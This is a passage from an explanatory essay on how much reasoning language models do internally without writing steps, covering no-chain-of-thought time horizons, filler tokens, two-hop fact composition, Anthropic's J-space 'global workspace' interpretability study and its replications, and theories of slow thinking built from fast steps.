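The argument also proves too much. The machine that looks up replies in Block's table of conversations doesn't think, even though people would have to think carefully to fill the table. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned the results of a search it never did itself. And if a skill needed a deliberate source to count as reasoning, a nurse who recognized a cue she had learned from a textbook would be reasoning, while a colleague who had picked up the same cue on the ward would not, even if exactly the same thing happened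 in both their minds.

Training on finished answers doesn't rule out reasoning in a quick skill either, since working through hidden steps may be the best way to predict those answers. When researchers test such a skill on new material, a drop in accuracy is most informative if the slow procedure still works on that material, as it did with the unusual sums.

People usually keep the slow procedure after they have acquired the quick skill. A practiced driver who hits ice can go back to thinking about the pedals, and Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. A network trained only to answer at once may have no slow procedure to go back to. But Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of short and long chains, and a single network could then either answer directly or write out every step. In their experiment, though, the input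 specified how long the answer should be, so the network didn't have to determine which method a problem called for.

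## How much a language model can work out before it writes anything

The networks in those experiments had learned to skip the steps of one particular task. General language models have mostly had no such training, but researchers can still keep them from writing out steps and see which questions they get right. They usually tell the model to give only the answer. Some also begin the reply with "Answer:" so that the next token has to be part of the answer.

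A model that must answer 27 × 14 without writing out any steps can hold the intermediate results, 280 (20 × 14) and 98 (7 × 14), only as numbers inside the network as its layers process the question. Researchers can roughly estimate how much a model can work out this way by making the questions harder until it fails, provided it hasn't memorized the answers.

### A horizon of three minutes

One way to measure how hard a question is for a model is by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues applied this measure to models that were not allowed to write a chain of thought (CoT). They tested 14 models,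 from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 collections of questions about mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects.

For each question they needed the average time a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some collections came with such times. For others the team timed a small number of people, and for the rest they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times after seeing examples of real ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. A curve of this kind has the form

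P(right) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If h were 3 minutes and b were 1, the model would get 75% of one-minute questions right and 25% of nine-minute questions.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, and the trend was similar when the team used only questions with measured human times.

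The time a person needs measures only how hard a question is for people, and a model may remember something that a person has to work out. GPT-5.5 therefore can't necessarily do in one pass everything a person can do in three minutes. Ward and colleagues included some factual recall questions, and they say their headline figure tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly".

They also measured difficulty in tokens instead of human time. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, try each question eight times, and took the fewest tokens it used to reach a right answer. On this scale GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, roughly two pages of text, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. Reasoning models can be long-winded, so a question that took o3-mini two pages doesn't necessarily need two pages of reasoning. But the two different scales give similar rates of growth, which is reassuring.

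### Slower growth than with written reasoning

Horizons have grown faster on software tasks where models can write as much as they like. Ward and colleagues give the doubling time there as 182 days, citing Kwa and colleagues. Over two years, or 730 days, the two rates give

2^(730/373) ≈ 4 and 2^(730/182) ≈ 16

The horizon for immediate answers would grow fourfold while the other horizon grew sixteenfold. Kwa and colleagues summarize their results as a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would make the second increase about elevenfold instead.

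The 373-day doubling time is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 167 to 691 days, or anything from a doubling to a 21-fold increase in two years. That interval includes 182 days, so the human-time measure alone doesn't rule out that both horizons grow equally fast. The token measure has a narrower interval, 341 to 571 days, but it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts. When the team looked at subjects separately, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than 182. The difference in growth rates is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

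According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning. That fits the history of reasoning models, but the tasks also differ. A model working on a software task can usually run its code, read the error message and try again. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A model that has to answer at once can't test its answer and correct it, so the gap between the trends doesn't only reflect the value of writing out steps.

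METR, which made the software measurements, has since reported much longer horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). Twelve hours is 240 times GPT-5.5's three minutes. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. By November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

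There are other reasons not to take the 240 literally. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The tasks may also be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, compares the 4-hour horizon on METR's chart at the stricter standard of 80% success with horizons of 9 minutes for actual work inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

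A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the systems, so raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 for o1 falls mostly within this easier range, which probably makes the first reasoning model look like a bigger advance than it was. Ward and colleagues' forecast that the horizon for immediate answers will reach about 25 minutes by 2030 falls in the same range. If difficulty follows the same pattern in their questions as in METR's tasks, that rise would be less impressive than it sounds.

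### Filler tokens

Ward and colleagues extended work by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gave models 907 mostly easy math competition problems and made them answer immediately. Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of them right.

The same model scored higher when meaningless text, which researchers call filler tokens, separated the problem from the answer. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Three hundred words of dummy Latin also raised the score to 51%, as did stating the problem five times.

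Filler can help because a network does some work at every token it reads. Later layers can use what earlier layers worked out at previous positions, so three hundred extra tokens provide three hundred extra places to calculate something. But filler doesn't add any layers, so it can't lengthen a chain of steps in which each one needs the result of the last. Writing out the reasoning can do that. Opus 4.5 got 91% of the problems right when allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, a gain of 46 percentage points, compared with 6 from filler.

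When each problem was stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a strong high school student three to four minutes. This is close to the three minutes that Ward and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, although the times here are all Opus 4.5's own estimates. In this range, the model correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but it got the number of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 wrong. The octopus problem has a standard solution, 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, while the other requires going through the possible digits, so the model may do better where it knows a formula.

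The effect also varied widely between models. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, stating the problem ten times raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 68%, but counting to 100 lowered it to 32%. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek V3's scores hardly changed in either case. Greenblatt can't tell whether filler helps with anything except arithmetic, since even the word problems involve some arithmetic.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that it does help with other things, at least a little. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions with a clear intermediate result. Some asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Others asked for a letter in a name the model first had to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, India. A third kind gave equations like ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asked for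 the value of 3da − 79.

| | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter in a name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question didn't help. The last result makes sense if the models use the extra tokens to work on the question, which they can't do until they have read it.

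To see what the models did there, Brauer and colleagues converted the network's internal numbers at each layer into token probabilities, which the network normally does only after its last layer. When the task was to add two facts, the first usually showed up early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts still showed up but the sum didn't, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

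They then tested whether the model uses these intermediate results. They took pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died, and copied only the internal numbers at the filler tokens from one question into the other. In 13% of cases the model then gave the answer to the other question. With the equations this happened only about 6% of the time, though the model changed its answer in about 35% of cases. The intermediate results therefore affect the answer, but the model doesn't depend on the filler for all of them.

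Brauer and colleagues conclude from the equations that filler is more like the model's ordinary quick processing with extra room than like a written derivation. Without filler, the intermediate values formed in order through the layers of a single pass. With filler, they still formed in order through the layers, but over more tokens. When the model wrote out its steps, each value formed just before the model wrote it down.

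### Joining two known facts

A simpler way to test hidden steps is to ask a two-hop question, which requires chaining two facts. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a person first recalls that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recalls his mother's name. Researchers like these questions because they can also ask about each fact separately. If the model knows both facts but still fails the two-hop question, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

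Such failures are common. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions that chain up to four facts, two fairly small models could answer every part of many questions and yet get the whole question wrong. The team's counts imply that, when a model knew all the separate facts, it answered this share of the full questions correctly:

| | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
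|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Newer and larger models have trouble too. Brauer and colleagues cite Greenblatt's finding that Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of three-fact questions right when it answered immediately and 34% when it answered after 300 filler tokens.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) looked to the training text to explain why models struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. They invented 100,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, university and employer, plus one friend and one enemy, and trained small networks from scratch on their biographies. A typical network answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when somebody's friend was born. Networks six times as large did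 no better.

The team then added training sentences that joined two facts, but only about some of the people. The networks learned to answer up to 76% of two-hop questions about those people, but still answered only 1% or 2% about everyone else, even when the team tried nine ways of writing the extra training text. Practice with two-hop questions didn't help the networks answer three-hop questions about anyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to join facts. Some of the correct two-hop answers may also have been recall, because the added sentences could have stated them outright.

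Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network on made-up facts, each linking one symbol to another. The network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step of another question in training. It failed when that fact had appeared in training only by itself, however long the training went on.

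The reason seems to be how the layers divide the work. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers only pass the answer on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the linking item, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this only for facts that appeared in two-hop questions during training, because the network stores the other facts only in its lower layers.

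If this is right, sending the linking item back through the lower layers should help, and it does. Zhang and colleagues built a network that runs its results through the same layers a second time, and it could answer all the kinds of two-hop question they tested. Brauer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Biran and others, in which moving internal numbers from a later layer to an earlier one in ordinary language models corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

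But running the layers twice isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on questions whose linking items had appeared in no two-hop training question, which seems stricter. Ordinary and looped networks answered almost none of these questions. Two versions of a new design answered almost all of them by converting the linking item back into the form in which a token first enters the network. The design worked only when the training covered just the answers. When the network had to learn to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and later fell, even though it still stored both facts.

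The new design does something inside the network that is close to what a model does when it writes. Once a model has written "Stevie Wonder", the name enters at the bottom of the network as an ordinary token, and all the layers are available to look up his mother. This may be a large part of why writing out even one intermediate step helps so much with such questions.

Language models can struggle even when the prompt gives all the facts and they don't need stored knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes questions in which the prompt lists the birth years of three people and identifies other people born in the same years. The model must then give the birth year of one of those others. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and most models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, did no better. The best design reached about 50%, but lost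 most of its advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came with the question.

All these networks are small compared with the leading models. Karmim and colleagues argue that size wouldn't change their conclusion, because more parameters can't make up for training a network never had. But they acknowledge that ordinary text might provide that training by accident, since related facts often appear together in it. DeepSeek V3 got 61% of the letter questions right without any filler, so a large model trained on ordinary text can join two facts much of the time.

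### Reasoning or recall?

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without taking two steps. It could connect "Superstition" directly with Stevie Wonder's mother because some page in its training text mentioned them together.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models reason step by step by finding the first layer at which they could read each item from the network. If a model works this way, the linking items should appear before the answer. They did for two-hop questions, but not for longer ones. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at about the fourth layer on average, and the first linking item at the fifth or sixth. The researchers propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select from them. They compare the early appearance of the answer to an intuition. An item could be present before anyone can read it,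 so the order isn't proof, but it is hard to reconcile with step-by-step reasoning.

Recall can't explain everything, though. The equations that Brauer and colleagues used contain arbitrary numbers, so a model has no memorized answer to recall. In the example above, it has to get from 51 to 81 and then to 164. The model may well have learned a method for such equations, but it still has to apply that method to these numbers. Copying the model's internal numbers from one question to another showed that the intermediate value affects the answer.

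Greenblatt first tested Opus 4.5 on several well-known collections of competition problems. Answering immediately, the model got 80% to 90% right and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. Greenblatt therefore turned to more obscure problems. On these, the model's success rate fell steadily as the problems got harder, which suggests that it was working out at least some of the answers.

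A model can hold an intermediate result and use it without writing anything down, which is one mark of deliberate reasoning. Models do this unreliably, and some small networks do it only for people or facts that appeared in similar chains during training. A network might also check its work by correcting an early mistake in a later layer, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it did. If the mistake happens in the last layers, as when DeepSeek V3 had both facts ready and failed to add them, the model can't check the sum until it has already given its answer.

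## Separating automatic from deliberate processing inside a model

A model may answer a two-step question correctly from memory, so researchers who want to know how it reached the answer have to look inside the network and change what they find there. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a large study of this kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked whether a few of the things a network represents are available for many kinds of reasoning, while the rest serve only routine processing.

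The idea came from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain why people have access to so little of what their brains do. In this theory, the brain has many specialized processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly independently. A small shared workspace takes in a selected piece of information and sends it to all of them. Someone who recognizes a face in a crowd can therefore say the person's name, remember their last meeting, and walk over. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory based on brain cells with long-range connections. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that people can put the contents of the workspace into words, that it holds very little at once, and that information enters it suddenly or not at all.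 The workspace does much the same job as working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define Type 2 processes.

### Reading unspoken words

The Jacobian lens takes the list of numbers that a network has for a token partway through its layers, and translates it into words. In effect, it works like this:

1. Change one number at a given layer very slightly, and measure how much each number in the last layer changes, both at this token and at every later one.
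2. Repeat this for every number in the list. The results form a table, which mathematicians call a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these tables over many tokens in 1,000 stretches of ordinary text.
4. Multiply the list by the averaged table, then apply the network's own final step to get token probabilities.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token t, t′ is token t or a later one, and E averages over tokens and texts. W is the network's own table for scoring tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

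Averaging matters because a pattern of numbers may lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps only the words that the pattern tends to promote in general, whether immediately or later. Brauer and colleagues use a simpler method to read hidden steps, applying the network's final step directly to its middle layers. This works well in late layers, but the Jacobian lens can also read earlier ones, where the network represents things differently.

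Every token in the vocabulary has its own pattern, and typically only about 25 patterns are strongly active at once. The J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues call it, is everything that such small combinations can represent. Put simply, it is the few patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. These patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in the network's internal activity. They carry meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end. After that, the lens mostly shows the next token.

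For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", then "seven" at later layers, and finally the rest of the word.

### Changing a hidden step

Seeing "nine" inside the network doesn't prove that the model used it, so the researchers tested this by swapping patterns. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how strongly each pattern was present, exchanged the two strengths, and left everything else unchanged.

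When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the model's J-space. When researchers replaced "spider" there with a six-legged animal, the model answered 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, this kind of swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

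The model seems to have used the animal before it computed the number of legs. Swapping the hidden step (the animal) took effect earlier than swapping the answer itself, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swap had simply inserted a new answer, because the pattern for "spider" contains a little of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the network's information about the hidden step mattered more inside the J-space than outside it. They identified that information by a separate method and split it into those two parts. Swapping the part inside the J-space, which was much smaller, changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the part outside did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from altering the J-space indirectly.

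Arithmetic gave an even clearer result. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, the answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so later layers were calculating with it, not just repeating it. This is the same test as changing 280 to 290 in a written calculation, but on steps the model never wrote. But swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition probably happened outside the J-space.

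Global workspace theory also predicts that many processes can use the same piece of information. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that the currency also changed to the yuan. If the network kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one replacement should have changed at most one of these answers.

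The swap worked best with countries, though. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The network may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in patterns that the lens doesn't capture.

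### Two uses of the same information

The researchers next tested which tasks don't need the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French when asked to name it. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

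The results were similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, although it affected only some of the answers. So finding a word with the lens is not enough to show that the model is using it for the task.

In another experiment, the information entered the J-space only when the task required it. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains, which helps them predict line breaks. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a passage with lines of regular length, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, spelled out, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

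The J-space also helps the model hold back an obvious answer. In one example, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country described. When the model had to name a different country, the removal made it about five times as likely to give the implied answer by mistake, averaged over 63 such items. Removing the pattern for something else of the same kind had a smaller effect. Frederick thought his puzzles measured a similar tendency in people to override a first answer.

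### Removing the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, removing it should damage that reasoning and leave routine processing intact. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space patterns over a range of layers. They tested light, medium and heavy removal, which differed in how many layers they covered. They left in place any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer.

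On questions with a hidden step, heavy removal cut Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from nearly perfect to near zero. Its predictions of ordinary text changed much less. The text stayed fluent and plausible, but the model sometimes lost track of things it had inferred from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper. As a control for both tests, the researchers also removed random directions, which are patterns unconnected to particular words.

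They then tried 14 tasks, with intact Haiku 4.5 as a reference:

| Result for Sonnet 4.5 with the J-space removed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| About as good as before, even under heavy removal | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Questions with a hidden step, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarizing, trivia questions (TriviaQA), translation, writing sonnets |
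| Much less damage with written steps than without | GSM8K word problems, once with a chain of thought and once answered directly |

The GSM8K result fits the rest of the evidence well, because a model that writes out its intermediate results has less need to hold them internally. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it this way too.

The other results don't match what people find easy or hard. Recalling a single fact usually takes no deliberation, yet performance fell on trivia questions and not on exam questions. One difference is that all five tasks in the first row require the model to choose, classify or copy something, while those in the second require it to produce something that isn't in the text it was given. The removal may therefore have damaged the ability to produce new content, which is broader than deliberate reasoning. The Spanish passages are better evidence for the proposed division,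 because the model could still write freely and the swap changed only what it said about the language. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 indicates how severe the damage was, but not whether removing other information would have hurt the same tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't need the J-space. This definition would be clear, but automatic processing would then survive the removal of the J-space by definition. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict which tasks will survive, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

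### One network with a division of labor

The study supports a functional division within a single trained network. The J-space's patterns are combinations of the same numbers that carry everything else, and they pass through the same layers, so the J-space isn't a separate component. The division appeared during training without anyone designing it, and it was already there before Anthropic trained the network to act as an assistant. Evans and Stanovich prefer to speak of two types of process rather than two systems, and that description suits this network well.

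Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The next is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream is a full global workspace, which broadcasts to a set of specialized modules.

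Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, they note that Gurnee and colleagues didn't find clearly separate modules, and that it's less obvious what broadcasting to the whole system would mean without such modules.

Their doubts about a unified stream partly concern the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next processing step in the network amplifies J-space patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones, and that some attention components specialize in carrying them from token to token. But the lens picks out patterns because they affect later output, so it would tend to find influential patterns even if each worked through a different mechanism. This objection is reasonable, although it doesn't explain why the same patterns should matter for naming the language of a passage and not for continuing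 the passage.

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark. They are not neutral, since they developed the theory, but they also asked for harder tests. One was a test of ignition, their term for the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input patterns for two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the network's state followed the proportions smoothly. From about the layer where the J-space begins, it settled on one country or the other.

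Another request concerned the J-space's capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. The count of 25 active patterns looked too high because people can hold only three or four items in working memory, but many of those patterns name related things.

The model could also represent two concepts while copying a sentence, without one displacing the other. When it had to do arithmetic alongside a concept, the computed answer appeared near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. Kahneman used this kind of interference to identify effort in people, though the effect here is modest.

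### Repeating the experiments on an open model

Anthropic's main results come from its own models, whose parameters outsiders can't inspect. So Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the inner mechanisms of language models, and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public parameters. In the external commentary, Nanda reports replicating the core claims and finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling.

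The individual results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word a model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Hidden concepts in multilingual questions and in text with typing errors | Replicated |
| Questions that chain two facts | Inconclusive |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

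The tests that bear most directly on reasoning either failed or were inconclusive. In the test with two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. A network asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. The timing of the swaps makes this explanation unlikely for Claude, but Nanda's team couldn't rule it out for Qwen.

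Nanda thinks the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model, and either is plausible. But for now, the best evidence that the J-space carries the steps of a longer calculation comes only from Claude. Nanda also doesn't list removing the whole J-space among the experiments the team repeated.

### What a single pass leaves out

The lens can find only concepts named by a single token, so "photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a second method that learns patterns for longer words from the passages leading up to them. With it they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. A harder problem is that the lens shows words without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts, and someone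 reading the lens has to guess which one the model has formed.

Besides using unwritten intermediate results, the model may also keep suppositions separate from facts. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" became more active in the J-space, but a separate measure of the code's language outside the J-space hardly changed. Real Python code changed that measure a great deal. So the network could represent the supposition without losing track of the code's actual language. A fuller test of decoupling would also check whether the model can draw conclusions from the supposition.

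The evidence for self-correction is weaker. When the model failed to obey an instruction not to think about something, "damn" and words for failure sometimes appeared in the J-space. In another test, the researchers began the model's reply with an option it would not have chosen. "BUT" then appeared in the J-space, but the model didn't go back and argue for the option it preferred. As in De Neys's model, a signal of conflict doesn't by itself amount to deliberation.

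A model also has little chance to correct itself within a single forward pass, because no layer can send its results back to an earlier one. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference from the brain, where loops of activity sustain the workspace and let a person keep working on the same thought. Successive layers can imitate such a loop for a limited number of steps, as they did in the arithmetic problem. Beyond that, the model has to rely on the tokens it writes, and each token carries far less information than the numbers that produced it.

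## Building slow reasoning out of fast steps

A language model has too few layers to finish a long calculation in one pass, but it can write down what it has so far and read it back. Several philosophers and psychologists think people reason in much the same way. In their view, slow thinking is a series of fast steps whose results the thinker stores and uses in later steps.

### Slow thinking in people

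The philosopher Keith Frankish gives long division as an example. Someone who can't see the answer writes the two numbers in a certain layout, which sets up an easier problem, such as how many times 7 goes into 45. The answer comes at once, and writing it down sets up the next easy problem. Frankish calls this "deliberative mastication". The person relies on quick processes to start each action, recognize and solve each small problem, and notice when the whole problem is finished. In slow thinking, people usually use inner speech or mental pictures instead of pencil marks. That would explain why slow thinking occupies working memory and why people can report its steps.

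De Neys holds that intuition determines when deliberation starts and stops. Frankish agrees, and adds that intuition also produces the deliberation in between. On this view, System 2 is a "virtual system" that quick processes create with the help of language, perception and working memory.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a less orderly case in a blog post, *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*. Jane is solving Wason's card puzzle, and her first thought is to turn over only the A. But she is in the habit of reflecting, so she pauses, and a sentence comes to mind: she once took a logic course, and what did they teach her? The question sets off another search of her memory. She recalls that one should look for a case where the first part of the rule is true and the second part false, and sees that she needs to turn over the A and the 7.

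Nobody gave Jane a layout, so she had to recall each next step as well as its result. Carruthers concludes that good reasoning depends heavily on what a person has learned. People may recall logic if they have learned it, or a practice from their culture, such as consulting the entrails of chickens.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, reaches a similar view from the definitions of Evans and Stanovich. In mental multiplication, each partial result comes to mind almost automatically, but the person also has to remember the original problem to know what is still missing. Sotala broke ten of Kahneman's examples of System 2 at work into quick parts. Someone counting the letter "a" on a page, for instance, recognizes each one at a glance and adds one to a number held in mind. Sotala still treats the store that holds such information, and the rules for using its contents, as belonging only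 to slow thinking. But these cannot work without quick processes to supply the contents and carry out the rules.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and model people as language models. In their model, the same network produces both intuition, which is a short chain of thought, and deliberation, which is a long one. In the bat and ball problem, the network gives substantial probability both to "10 cents" and to the start of an equation. The person feels this competition as doubt and, having learned the habit, responds by thinking step by step. Rehearsing digits disrupts this thinking because the digits keep displacing the chain's latest step. This accounts for the experiments in which a memory task made people's logic worse, though a theory with two separate systems can account for them too.

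### The case for a separate component

Other researchers think quick steps and a store are not enough. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, argues that language models capture human intuition well, including some of its faults, such as judging arguments more accurately when the logical conclusion is also believable. But people can also follow explicit rules and manipulate symbols, and Sun thinks a machine needs a separate symbolic component to do this properly. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, also classes neural networks with System 1 and argues, based on the amount of computation needed, that intelligent behavior requires a System 2 component.

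Both cite language models' failures at formal reasoning, which were more common when they wrote. Frankish and Sotala also add something to the quick processes, so the two sides agree about more than it may seem. They disagree about whether a store that the same network reads and writes is enough, or whether something that works differently has to operate on it. A puzzle about shuffled cups makes this disagreement easier to examine.

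### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Writing down the new order after each swap makes the puzzle easy:

| Swap | New order |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 2 | E B C D A |
| Positions 3 and 5 | E B A D C |

Writing each line requires only a quick look at the line above and the next swap. Everything earlier can be ignored, so the thousandth swap is no harder than the first.

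Without the written lines, the puzzle is much harder. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because the order matters. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order gives E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

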